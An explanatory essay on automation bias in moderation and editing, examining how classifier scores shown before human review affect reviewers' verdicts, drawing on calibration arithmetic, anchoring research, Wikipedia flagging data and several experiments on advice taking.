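# Automation bias in moderation and editing: what happens when a classifier score arrives before human review

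## How a classifier score reaches a human reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, when checking the evidence would have shown the machine was wrong. Psychologists described it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. It is now relevant to moderators and editors too, because platforms, forums, magazines and journals run software on incoming posts and manuscripts. Within seconds, the software gives each item a classifier score, such as the estimated probability that a comment breaks a rule or the share of an essay that appears to be machine-written. The reviewer often sees this score before reading the item.

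Seeing a classifier score before deciding can help a reviewer avoid a mistake or lead them to make one, depending partly on where in the process the score appears and what it measures.

### From submission to appeal

When a reader comments on a newspaper article, the comment system may send the text to a classifier. For most of the past decade, that classifier was often Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text from 0 to 1 for "toxicity". *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports a response time of 100 milliseconds, a peak load of 500 million requests a day, and users including the New York Times and Vox Media. The service ends on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the practice it made familiar, scoring comments with a classifier, will continue.

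The publisher then sets a threshold, and the system flags any comment that scores above it. The newsroom comment system in Coral's *Toxic Comments* has a default threshold of 0.8. The forum software Discourse can also apply a threshold while the author is still typing, and ask whether they really want to post. Staffing matters as much as accuracy in choosing the threshold. Modsys, a third-party site that reproduces guidance for Perspective, suggests that a platform with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest, while a large publisher might read every comment and spend extra time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. A comment that scores 0.85 would therefore be flagged under Coral's default threshold but published without review on the platform with few moderators.

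The largest platforms also have to rank flagged posts for review. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), software may remove a post outright when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and it ranks less certain cases for human teams. Meta (2024) lists the main ranking factors as severity, how fast people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break a rule. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube and Spotify sort comments into bins such as public, held for review and likely spam.

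The post then appears on a reviewer's screen. Meta's *Training review teams* describes tools that include a standard layout for each type of content and a highlighter for slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. Even when no number appears, a highlight works partly like a score because it points to the suspicious words before the reviewer has read the sentence around them. Review is score-first if the reviewer sees the score with the item or before it, and judgement-first if the reviewer records a provisional verdict before seeing the score.

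The reviewer keeps the post, removes it or escalates it, and the person who posted it may appeal. An appeal can correct a decision without showing how the reviewer reached it. In one case before the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, Meta could not explain why two reviewers had wrongly removed a post, because it does not require moderators to record their reasons beyond classifying the content. Meta also uses reviewers' decisions to train its software, so if a reviewer removes a harmless post because it was flagged, the removal can enter the training data as evidence that the flag was right.

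Manuscripts follow much the same path at lower volume. A short-story magazine, for example, might use a detector to screen for machine-written text, with a threshold of 50%. An author uploads a story that scores 62%, so it goes into a separate folder. An editor opens it with the score beside the title, reads two pages, finds the prose a little flat and declines it. The author, who wrote every word, emails to ask why. The prose may have been flat, but the editor has no good way of knowing whether it would have seemed flat without the score.

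The score has at least two effects in these examples, and they call for different remedies. It determines which items a person sees, and when. In the moderation workflow that *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) takes as its model, comments that no rule catches stay up without review, so no reviewer can correct the miss. The score also influences the reviewer's judgment, as when the editor reads the story as flat because of the percentage.

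The score can also change how much effort the reviewer spends. A moderator may skim a comment scored 0.05, or stop reading once the highlighted phrase seems enough to decide the case. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check machine-suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. When correcting a figure meant extra work, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The experiment did not involve moderation, but a moderation tool that requires a written justification for overriding a flag creates a similar incentive.

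Hiding the score would remove much of its influence on reviewers' judgment. But the classifier would still determine which posts they review, and they would still know that software had flagged each post in the queue.

### What the number means

A score of 80 beside an item can mean at least three things. It can mean an 80% chance that the item breaks the rule, however mildly. It can mean that the item is severe, placing it high on a scale of nastiness. It can also mean that 80% of the document looks machine-written, which is different from an 80% chance that a machine wrote all of it. AI-text detectors mix up these meanings in different ways.

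Vendors also blur the difference between probability and severity. Protecto's *Scoring System* (2026) presents a toxicity score as a probability, while the company's *Toxicity Detection* page describes 1.0 as an "extremely strong presence" of the category. A moderator who has read only the second page could reasonably take a high score for a mild insult to mean that the post is vicious.

Researchers also disagree about what Perspective's score means. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) uses the common reading, in which a score of 0.7 is intended to mean that seven in ten readers would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading, arguing that in practice the score does not correspond to severity, prevalence, or agreement among the people who labelled the training data.

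A probability score is well calibrated if, among all the items that score 0.7, about 70% are of the kind the classifier is meant to detect. Calibration depends on the items being scored as well as the classifier, so it can fail when those items change. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real comment section resembles. Suppose a comment that scored 0.9 had exactly a 90% chance of being toxic in that set. On a site where 10% of comments are toxic, and where toxic and harmless comments otherwise look like those in the balanced set, a comment with the same score would have a 50% chance of being toxic. If only 1% of the site's comments were toxic, the chance would be about 8%.

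Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and it gave a sentence the same score whoever wrote it and whatever came before. A moderator can fill in this missing information by reading to the end and looking at the thread, but it is much harder to notice when a model has changed. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored an existing collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective. Around 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. A threshold tuned to the old version would have let through many items it used to catch.

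Even a stable classifier with excellent test results can produce flags that are wrong half the time. The reason is the base rate, the share of all items that really are of the kind the classifier looks for. Consider a detector that catches 90% of machine-written submissions and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and give it 1,000 submissions:

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written submissions | 100 | 10 |
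| True flags | 90 | 9 |
| Machine-written items missed | 10 | 1 |
| Human-written submissions | 900 | 990 |
| False flags | 9 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 48% |

With a catch rate *c*, a false-flag rate *f* and a base rate *b*, the share of flags that are right is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). The detector is the same in both columns, but an editor who rejects every flagged story does fairly well at the first magazine and rejects slightly more human-written stories than machine-written ones at the second. A detector can pass 99% of human texts and still be wrong in half of its flags.

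False positives, acceptable items that the classifier flags, can also lead moderators to reject a tool. Lai and colleagues report that they once ran a toxicity model on a subreddit, a topic forum on Reddit, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many acceptable comments. A low base rate of toxic comments may have contributed, though a model trained on other communities' comments will also make more mistakes.

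The absence of a flag is much more reliable. At the 10% base rate, only 10 of the 901 unflagged submissions are machine-written. An editor who stops checking unflagged submissions will be right about 99% of the time, and so will get very little warning of the misses.

### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues set out to study that kind of relaxed checking in cockpits. *Automation Bias* describes the problem as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to report it, as when a moderator lets an unflagged threat stand. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite other evidence against it, as when a moderator removes a harmless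 post because it is flagged.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, tested 80 undergraduates on a simplified flight simulator. The students steered towards a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and responded to 100 events. Half of them had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended actions. She told this group that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate. The monitor failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without a monitor. The monitor gave false instructions on six other events, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though the correct reading was in front of them. Only one student followed none of the six.

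The aided group in the experiment still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group, because the monitor helped on the many events it got right. A tool can therefore be worth having even if it causes automation bias. The students made errors by following the monitor even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%.

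The students had a gauge that was always right, so following the monitor against it was plainly a mistake. Moderators have no such gauge. If a moderator removes a borderline joke after seeing a high score, only an independent standard for the right verdict can settle whether the moderator made a mistake or noticed a real problem with it.

Asking reviewers whether a score influenced their decision is unlikely to settle the question. In a study by Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots explaining their decisions tended to "remember" supporting cues that had never appeared. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but those who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors.

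Anchoring, the pull of an early number or verdict on a later judgement, is an older finding and does not require a machine. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Trust in the source cannot explain the result, because the number came from a wheel. This suggests that telling moderators to distrust a score may not stop it from influencing their decisions.

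A person's own first attempt can also act as an anchor. In the same article, students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same product in ascending order gave a median answer of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups seem to have worked out the first few steps and adjusted too little from there. In judgement-first review, reviewers may likewise stay too close to their provisional verdict when a correct score arrives.

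People can also trust a classifier too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust a machine's judgement and prefer a human's. Beck and colleagues summarise research by Dietvorst and others showing that this aversion grows once people have seen an algorithm err, even where the algorithm outperforms people overall. A moderator who has dismissed twenty clearly wrong flags in a morning may also dismiss the twenty-first, even though it is correct. The result is under-response, where reviewers adjust their judgement towards a score less than its accuracy warrants.

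### Measuring the pull

To tell these tendencies apart, researchers need to know how far a person moved. The usual experiment, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) describes, asks for an estimate, shows some advice and then asks for a final answer. The measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a reviewer would have put the chance that an essay is machine-written at 30, sees a score of 90 and answers 60. The reviewer moved 30 of the 60 points towards the score, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the reviewer adopted it completely. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) describe the final answer as a weighted average of the initial answer and the advice, and the formula recovers the weights. For advice between people, Yaniv (2004) found in *Receiving Other People's Advice* that respondents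 tended to give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's.

The formula doesn't work when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it needs both to be on the same scale. For a plain keep-or-remove verdict, researchers instead count how often people switch to the machine's answer, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. Score-first review is also harder to measure, because the reviewer never records an opinion before seeing the score. For such studies, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw the advice with a control group who judged the same cases without it.

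Giving a classifier score a large weight doesn't prove bias, because a good score carries information and a reviewer who ignored it would make worse decisions. Bednarik and Schultze's *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* examines how much weight a person should give advice to reach the best estimate. In the simplest case, the reviewer's and classifier's errors each average zero and are uncorrelated. The best weight on the score is then the reviewer's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. That weight is 0.5 if the variances are equal, 0.8 if the classifier's is a quarter of the reviewer's, and 0.2 if it is four times the reviewer's. The reviewer who moved from 30 to 60 after seeing a score of 90 should have moved to 78 in the second case and 42 in the third.

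How people respond to a wrong score is a better test of reliance than how often they agree with the classifier. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and warns that a high rate of agreement with an accurate system may only be compliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start provide no information about reliance. Researchers therefore need to look at cases where the two disagreed at first, and count those where the person was right separately from those where the machine was right.

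An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows that people can respond correctly to AI advice more often without getting better at telling good advice from bad. The AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials, and participants saw it in one of four displays, from a bare recommendation to one with a breakdown and explanations. The share of trials in which they followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest, because participants with the richer displays followed the AI more often. Across all four displays, participants overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice, so they accepted roughly six in ten wrong recommendations. A participant who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75% on the same measure.

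## Four views on when the reviewer should see the score

While a reviewer on a platform thinks, the queue grows and some of the posts in it spread, so delay can do harm that it doesn't do in an experiment. The people who run review teams and the researchers who study them disagree about when a reviewer should see the score, and some doubt that the reviewer is much of a safeguard either way.

### Show the score at once

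The case for using scores early starts with the volume of posts. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Facebook, treats moderation as a queueing problem, with billions of posts a day and thousands of reviewers. Suppose one reviewer clears 60 posts an hour, and a threat that draws 2,000 views an hour joins the back of a queue of 300. A reviewer working in order of arrival would reach the threat after five hours and 10,000 views, but would open it next if the queue put the most harmful posts first.

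Facebook's reviewers once worked mainly through reports from users. According to Meta, they often spent too much time on posts that were mild or plainly within the rules, and many of their decisions were of little use for training its software. The company responded by ranking the queue. The ranking takes account of expected review time as well as a post's severity and likely spread, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), which summarises papers on Meta's practice. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* adds that software also routes posts to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge. Facebook acknowledged in 2020 that its teams would be less likely to look at low-severity reports that few people were seeing.

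In one of the models in that summary, a reviewer who opens a post observes its true severity. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable but rules out automation bias, because a bad score can only delay the right verdict, not change it.

Newspapers such as the New York Times adopted toxicity scores for similar reasons. A comment thread is busy for a few hours, so most of its readers never see a comment that an editor approves the next day. With a tool like Coral, the editor could let low-scoring comments through and start by reviewing those the software had already marked.

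Volunteer moderators have even less time. On Reddit, many of them rely on AutoModerator, a bot that reports or deletes comments containing words they choose. Lai and colleagues cite interviews with 16 moderators as evidence that the bot made their work more efficient. Park and colleagues cite several studies in which highlighting offensive language helped people moderate faster.

The argument about waiting supports ranking the queue by score, but a platform could do that without showing reviewers the score. The best case for showing it comes from *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which reports a test with professional video moderators at Google. These reviewers had to apply hundreds of detailed rules to long videos they had no time to watch in full. The researchers first gave them a line graph of the model's scores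 along the video's timeline, so they could jump to the peaks. A later version marked suspect segments, which the reviewer could accept or reject. The team set the model to catch as much as possible and relied on people to throw out the false alarms, reasoning that checking a suggestion is easier than finding a violation from scratch.

In the test, 400 ordinary reviewers worked to productivity targets, and 150 more experienced reviewers without targets supplied the reference verdicts. On ordinary traffic, the graph raised the ordinary reviewers' precision (the share of their removals that the experienced reviewers agreed with) by about 10% relative to review without hints, and the marked segments raised it by about another 10%. Reviewers with the graph also spent 20% less time on rule-breaking videos longer than half an hour.

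Deodhar and colleagues raise the concern about automation bias but report little sign of it. Reviewers accepted 35% of the suggested segments, close to the 40% the team had designed to be correct, and 56% of the segments they submitted did not overlap with any suggestion. The second figure is more reassuring because it shows that reviewers kept looking beyond the suggestions. The 35% acceptance rate shows only that they rejected about the right number of suggestions, and they could still have rejected the wrong ones.

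### Let the reviewer judge first

Someone who accepts all of this can still object that a reviewer's verdict reached after seeing the score is no longer separate evidence. For example, suppose the classifier and the reviewer are each right about 80 of 100 posts, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| How the reviewer works | Posts where reviewer and classifier agree | Share of those verdicts that are right | Classifier mistakes the reviewer disputes |
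|---|---|---|---|
| Judges without the score | 68 | 94% | 16 of 20 |
| Adopts the score half the time | 84 | 86% | 8 of 20 |
| Always adopts the score | 100 | 80% | 0 of 20 |

The reviewer is right 80 times out of 100 in every row, so measuring accuracy alone would not show any difference between the rows. But if a site sent disputed posts to a senior moderator, that moderator would review 16 of the classifier's mistakes in the first row and 8 in the second.

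People who favour showing scores also rely on this reasoning when they test their models. Deodhar and colleagues measured their model's improvement using labels that reviewers had produced without seeing its suggested segments. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes comparing a new system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers before launch. That comparison would be much less useful if the reviewers had seen the system's answers.

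The remedy is for reviewers to make a provisional judgement before they see the score, then have a chance to change it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who agreed with the AI less often when they had to commit to a judgement first, whether or not the AI was right. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, lists the same step among promising ways to improve decisions that people make with algorithms. Neither paper treats it as proven, and Fogliato and colleagues wrote that researchers poorly understood its effects.

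A ranked queue makes it hard to hide the score fully, because a place near the top reveals a high score even when the number is hidden. A team could mix in unflagged posts to blur that signal, but each one would take a review that might have gone to a harmful post.

### Divide the cases

Under both arrangements, a person still has to look at every post in the queue. Lai and colleagues think this is the wrong model for moderation. They argue that it suits bail hearings, where each decision matters a great deal and a judge must make it anyway. In moderation, a single comment usually matters little, and the difficulty is the number of comments.

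They propose conditional delegation. Before the classifier goes live, moderators search their own community's comments for a keyword and check how the model handles the comments that contain it. If it does well on comments with a particular slur, for example, the moderators add that word to a list. From then on, the system hides a comment or reports it for review only if the comment contains a listed word and the model rates it toxic. The moderators decide once for each keyword whether to rely on the model.

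Platforms more often divide cases by the classifier's confidence, a practice called selective automation. Facebook had long handled spam this way, and in 2020 it extended the approach to every kind of violation where its systems found an extremely high likelihood of a breach. In a post quoted by the trade publication Social Media Today, LinkedIn said its software decides about 10% of queued content, with precision "better than the performance of a typical human reviewer", and people handle the rest. Drawing on a fact-checking experiment, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky argue that the gain comes from automating the decisions where the classifier is confident, and that showing people the scores for the remaining cases adds little.

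Confidence is a convenient way to divide items because the classifier supplies it for each one. But it is the classifier's own estimate, and it can be high for a wrong prediction when that kind of comment was rare in the training data. Lai and colleagues' keyword rules let moderators keep such comments away from the model, but they require more preparation and are a fairly crude test.

Green, who writes about government, would base the choice on how much a decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is for that purpose. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the algorithm should mostly decide, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is weak, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the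 algorithm only if research shows that it helps them. By this test, a platform might automate decisions about spam but leave bullying to people however high the score, since Facebook itself points out that judging whether someone is being bullied can depend heavily on context.

Meta (2026) now plans to give AI systems more of the work on scams, drug sales and repetitive graphic content, and to keep people for the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that language models took over roughly half of human moderation requests in 2025, with a target above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. If that happens, the timing of a score will matter for far fewer decisions, though they will include some of the hardest.

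### Do not rely on the reviewer

Green's main argument is that a human reviewer is a poor safeguard no matter when the score appears. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official papers on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 of the European Union's data protection regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand that human input be "meaningful". All of them rest on the assumption that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes.

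He finds little evidence for it. In studies he cites, automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. London police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges erred the other way, often overriding recommendations to release defendants and so locking up more people. None of these people were moderators, though Green notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government.

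Green argues that the task itself is the problem. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to pick out its bad predictions, which is harder than making their own. Telling them to give the score only limited weight doesn't help. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score at sentencing, and upheld Loomis's sentence because it would have been the same without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentencing if it isn't allowed to change any sentences.

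He also objects that the requirement protects the wrong people. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers who had used it. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Without an officer in the loop, the decision to buy and use such a system would have been much harder to defend. A platform is similarly protected if it tells a user that a person reviewed the removal when that person spent ten seconds confirming a flag.

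Green writes that simply removing human oversight is "certainly not" the answer. He wants the institution to bear the burden of proof before it adopts an algorithm. It would have to explain in writing why the algorithm belongs in the decision and show by experiment that people can oversee it, testing first laypeople in a laboratory and then the professionals who will use it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep tracking how often staff override the algorithm and for whom. For a moderation team, the equivalent experiment would be a trial of its own moderators with and without the score. The approval step is harder to adapt, because a platform has no elected body.

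The usual reply is that a weak check is better than none. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) reports policy experts' argument that fully automatic moderation is undesirable however accurate it becomes. Recent complaints from inside Meta strengthen that reply. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays Guardian interviews in which employees described "skeleton teams", AI systems that miss nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly removed posts that are now harder to get restored. The employees also pointed out that a model repeats its mistake at machine speed. Its mistake can therefore affect more posts than a single reviewer sees.

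Meta answers that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more real violations, and that users can appeal. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that these figures come from internal tests that nobody outside Meta has verified, and that Meta hasn't explained what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. The evidence that AI wrongly removes posts is also thin. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, could document a reply in only 98 of 296 cases with a reported appeal in the first half of 2026, but its records don't show that the removals were wrong or that AI caused them.

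So the complaints count much more against a company that accepts Green's low opinion of reviewers but skips his demand for public evidence than against Green himself.

### Where the views part

When reviewers should see the score depends largely on how strongly it influences them. If they mostly disregard bad scores, hiding the score has little benefit. If they tend to give scores too little weight, judgement-first review could make this worse by anchoring them on their own verdict. The case for dividing the work can hold either way, because it requires only that people handle scores badly.

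How strongly a score influences reviewers is a separate question from when they should see it, because a strong influence might be just as strong after a provisional verdict. Judgement-first review has to produce a verdict that is the reviewer's own, while leaving the reviewer willing to abandon it when the score is right. Green expects designs like this to help somewhat but doubts that any design can fix the problem completely.

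Judging a comment before seeing the score also has to fit into the time available. A moderator who spends 20 seconds on a comment gets through 180 an hour, and spending five more seconds on a provisional verdict would reduce that to 144. Automating a tenth of the queue, as LinkedIn does, would free about two seconds for each remaining comment. An experiment can measure whether judging first takes longer.

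When a reviewer and a classifier each give a keep-or-remove verdict on the same posts, the more accurate one overall must be right in most of their disagreements, but the margin can be small. Suppose Meta's 13% figure is accurate and, on some set of posts, the reviewers make 100 mistakes and the AI makes 87, with 50 in common. They disagree on 87 posts. The AI is right about 50 of them and the reviewers about 37, or 43%. A rule that the AI always wins would discard those 37 correct verdicts, which could be concentrated in satire or in one language. Keeping them requires reviewers to recognize when they are right and the AI is wrong, and Green doubts that they can.

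A second reviewer might help, but the table of 100 posts applies to that person too. Someone who sees the same score and the first reviewer's verdict may add little. The benefit also depends on which cases the second reviewer sees. Some agencies require a supervisor's approval whenever staff override the algorithm, a practice Green thinks researchers should evaluate. In moderation, that rule would send every rejected flag to a second reviewer but would miss the wrong flags that the first reviewer accepted.

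## How far a displayed score moves a verdict

To measure how far a score moves a verdict, researchers need to compare reviewers' verdicts on similar items with and without the score displayed. Few platforms publish enough data for an outsider to do this with working moderators. Wikipedia is an exception, because anyone can download its editing history and look up the thresholds behind its flags.

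### What a flag does on Wikipedia

Wikipedia volunteers check the list of recent changes for vandalism and other damage, and can revert a bad edit, which restores the page to an earlier version. Those who switch on a tool called RCFilters also see coloured dots beside some edits. The dots are based on scores from ORES, a classifier that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that an edit is damaging. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange means "likely damaging" and red means "very likely damaging".

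TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, compared edits just above and just below each threshold in 23 language editions. Suppose the orange flag starts at 0.60. An edit that scores 0.61 gets the flag and one that scores 0.59 doesn't, although the two are almost equally likely to be damaging. If volunteers revert the first much more often, the flag is the likely reason. This method, called regression discontinuity, works much like a randomised trial near the threshold, as long as nothing else changes there and people can't control which side their edits fall on.

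The researchers kept only edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold and excluded bot edits. They counted an edit as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours.

| Flag | Share reverted just below the threshold | Share reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging (yellow) | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| Likely damaging (orange) | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| Very likely damaging (red) | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

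The yellow flag roughly tripled the chance of a revert, and the orange flag nearly doubled it. These figures cover all edits near a threshold, whether or not the people watching them used RCFilters. The tool also hides yellow flags by default, so the effect on a volunteer who did see one was probably larger. The red result is the least reliable, because on some editions bots revert edits above the red threshold.

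Reverts could jump because the flag leads volunteers to open more edits, even if it doesn't change their judgement. Volunteers can't read every edit, and the dots help them choose. Suppose they open 20% of the unflagged edits near the yellow threshold and revert 28% of those they open, or 5.6% of all such edits. If the flag led them to open 60% and they judged these as before, they would revert 16.8%. That would account for nearly the whole jump without any automation bias. The study counted reverts but had no record of which edits people had looked at, so its data can't separate the effect of opening more edits from a change in judgement.

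TeBlunthuis and colleagues looked for signs that the flags caused bad reverts. Sometimes a third editor undoes a revert, which suggests that the original edit was acceptable. Among reverts of edits by people without an account, the share that a third editor undid fell slightly, from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange threshold and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red threshold. They found no clear change at the yellow threshold, or for account holders without a profile page. The flags don't seem to have led to a large increase in reverts that other editors rejected.

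Even if a smaller share of reverts is disputed, the number of disputed reverts can rise because volunteers revert more edits. Just below the orange threshold, volunteers reverted 33.5% of edits by people without an account, and just above it they reverted 50.2%. For every 1,000 such edits, that is about 10 disputed reverts without the flag and 14 with it. This count also misses some wrong reverts, because a third editor has to notice a mistake before undoing it and may be looking at the same coloured dot.

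The flags also made reverts depend less on whether an editor had an account. Volunteers can see this, and they are more likely to revert edits by people without one. Just below the orange threshold, they reverted 33.5% of edits by people without accounts and 15.5% of edits by account holders. Just above it, they reverted 50.2% and 44.5%, so the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 6. The flag seems to have drawn attention to damage by people whom volunteers would otherwise have trusted.

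The pattern was the opposite for profile pages. At the yellow threshold, the revert rate rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for account holders without a profile page, but only from 4% to 7.4% for those with one. A newspaper moderator might likewise take a flag more seriously on a new reader's comment than on a regular's, even if both comments had the same score.

### Advice in a dispute

An experiment can remove the effect on attention by giving every participant a fixed set of items to judge. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) did this with disputes from Dianping, a Chinese site where people review restaurants, hotels and other local businesses. Dianping publishes some disputes between consumers and merchants and asks other users to vote on them. The 50 participants were ordinary users of such platforms, not professional moderators. Each read 70 disputes and rated them on a five-point scale,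 from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer. Half of the participants also saw a suggestion that they believed came from an AI.

The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, using the verdicts and reasons of Dianping's own voters to keep the quality of the advice steady. Because nobody received deliberately wrong advice, the experiment can't show how often people accept a bad suggestion, though it can show whether advice makes them more or less open to other kinds of persuasion.

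The researchers took 100 real disputes and made altered versions, each with one change. For example, they added a mention of platform rules, an offer of compensation, a threat, some technical jargon or an empty link to one side's statement. They then compared verdicts on the original and altered versions.

Without the AI suggestion, five of the ten kinds of change moved verdicts significantly towards the merchant. An offer of compensation raised the share of "support the merchant" answers by 15.5 percentage points, and a threat raised it by 11.2. Verdicts moved in the merchant's favour whichever side made the offer or threat. In interviews, participants described a merchant's offer as sincere but a consumer's request for a discount as unreasonable.

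The suggestions weakened some of these effects. In disputes with a threat, support for the consumer was 12.1 points higher among people who saw a suggestion than among those who didn't. Jargon no longer had a significant effect. But when a statement cited platform rules, support for the merchant was 8.3 points higher with the suggestion than without it.

The empty links also helped the merchant in the group with AI, though they had made no significant difference in the group without it. One participant found citations more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", but no AI had verified them. An editor could make the same mistake by taking a manuscript's low score from an AI-text detector as a sign that its references are sound.

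The kind of reasons given with a suggestion also mattered. Reasons against one side moved participants towards the consumer, but reasons in favour of a side had no significant effect. A moderation tool that lists only reasons for removing a post might therefore influence a reviewer more than one that also explains why the post could be acceptable.

With only 25 people in each group and many comparisons, the individual figures are uncertain. The paper also gives the same test statistic, 4.375, for three different effects, and in one case the statistic doesn't match the reported p-value, so at least one number is probably a misprint. The broader finding is still useful for moderation. Advice can make a reviewer less responsive to one irrelevant cue and more responsive to another, and an average across all cases could hide both changes.

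### When the score is right and when it is wrong

To measure the effect of wrong scores, researchers need items with known answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. The experts judged 20 images without AI, then the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The task is reasonably similar to one kind of text screening, because some AI-text detectors also report a percentage, and people find such percentages hard to judge by eye.

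The AI was a working model that the researchers had trained on one collection of breast cancer images and also used on images from two others. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Even so, the experts did better with it. When they had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

In their final answers, the experts on average gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. The weight on the AI's estimate was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when the expert's was closer.

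For an expert who first said 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60%, the researchers' fitted models predict a final answer of about 56% if the AI was closer to the truth and about 46% if the expert was. The experts seem to have been somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, but bad advice still moved them away from their own better answers.

The weights may overstate that ability. People who look at an image again after two weeks often give a different answer, even without AI. If their first estimate was far too high or too low, the second will tend to be closer to the truth, and therefore closer to an accurate AI's estimate. Some of the movement that looks like following good advice could be this correction. Every expert made the second estimate with the AI, so we can't tell how much without a control group that judged the images twice on their own.

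Many moderation systems turn a score into a verdict at a threshold, and the pathology results look less favourable when judged that way. The researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the threshold that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted judgements, the experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38.

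Advice can reduce the average error and still turn more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If the true share is 40%, an expert who moves from 60% to 45% is much closer to the truth, but the verdict stays the same. If the true share is 30%, an expert who moves from 28% to 22% has changed the estimate only a little but is now on the wrong side of the threshold. The 67 cases don't show the net effect on verdicts because they leave out experts who first agreed with the AI and then moved away from it.

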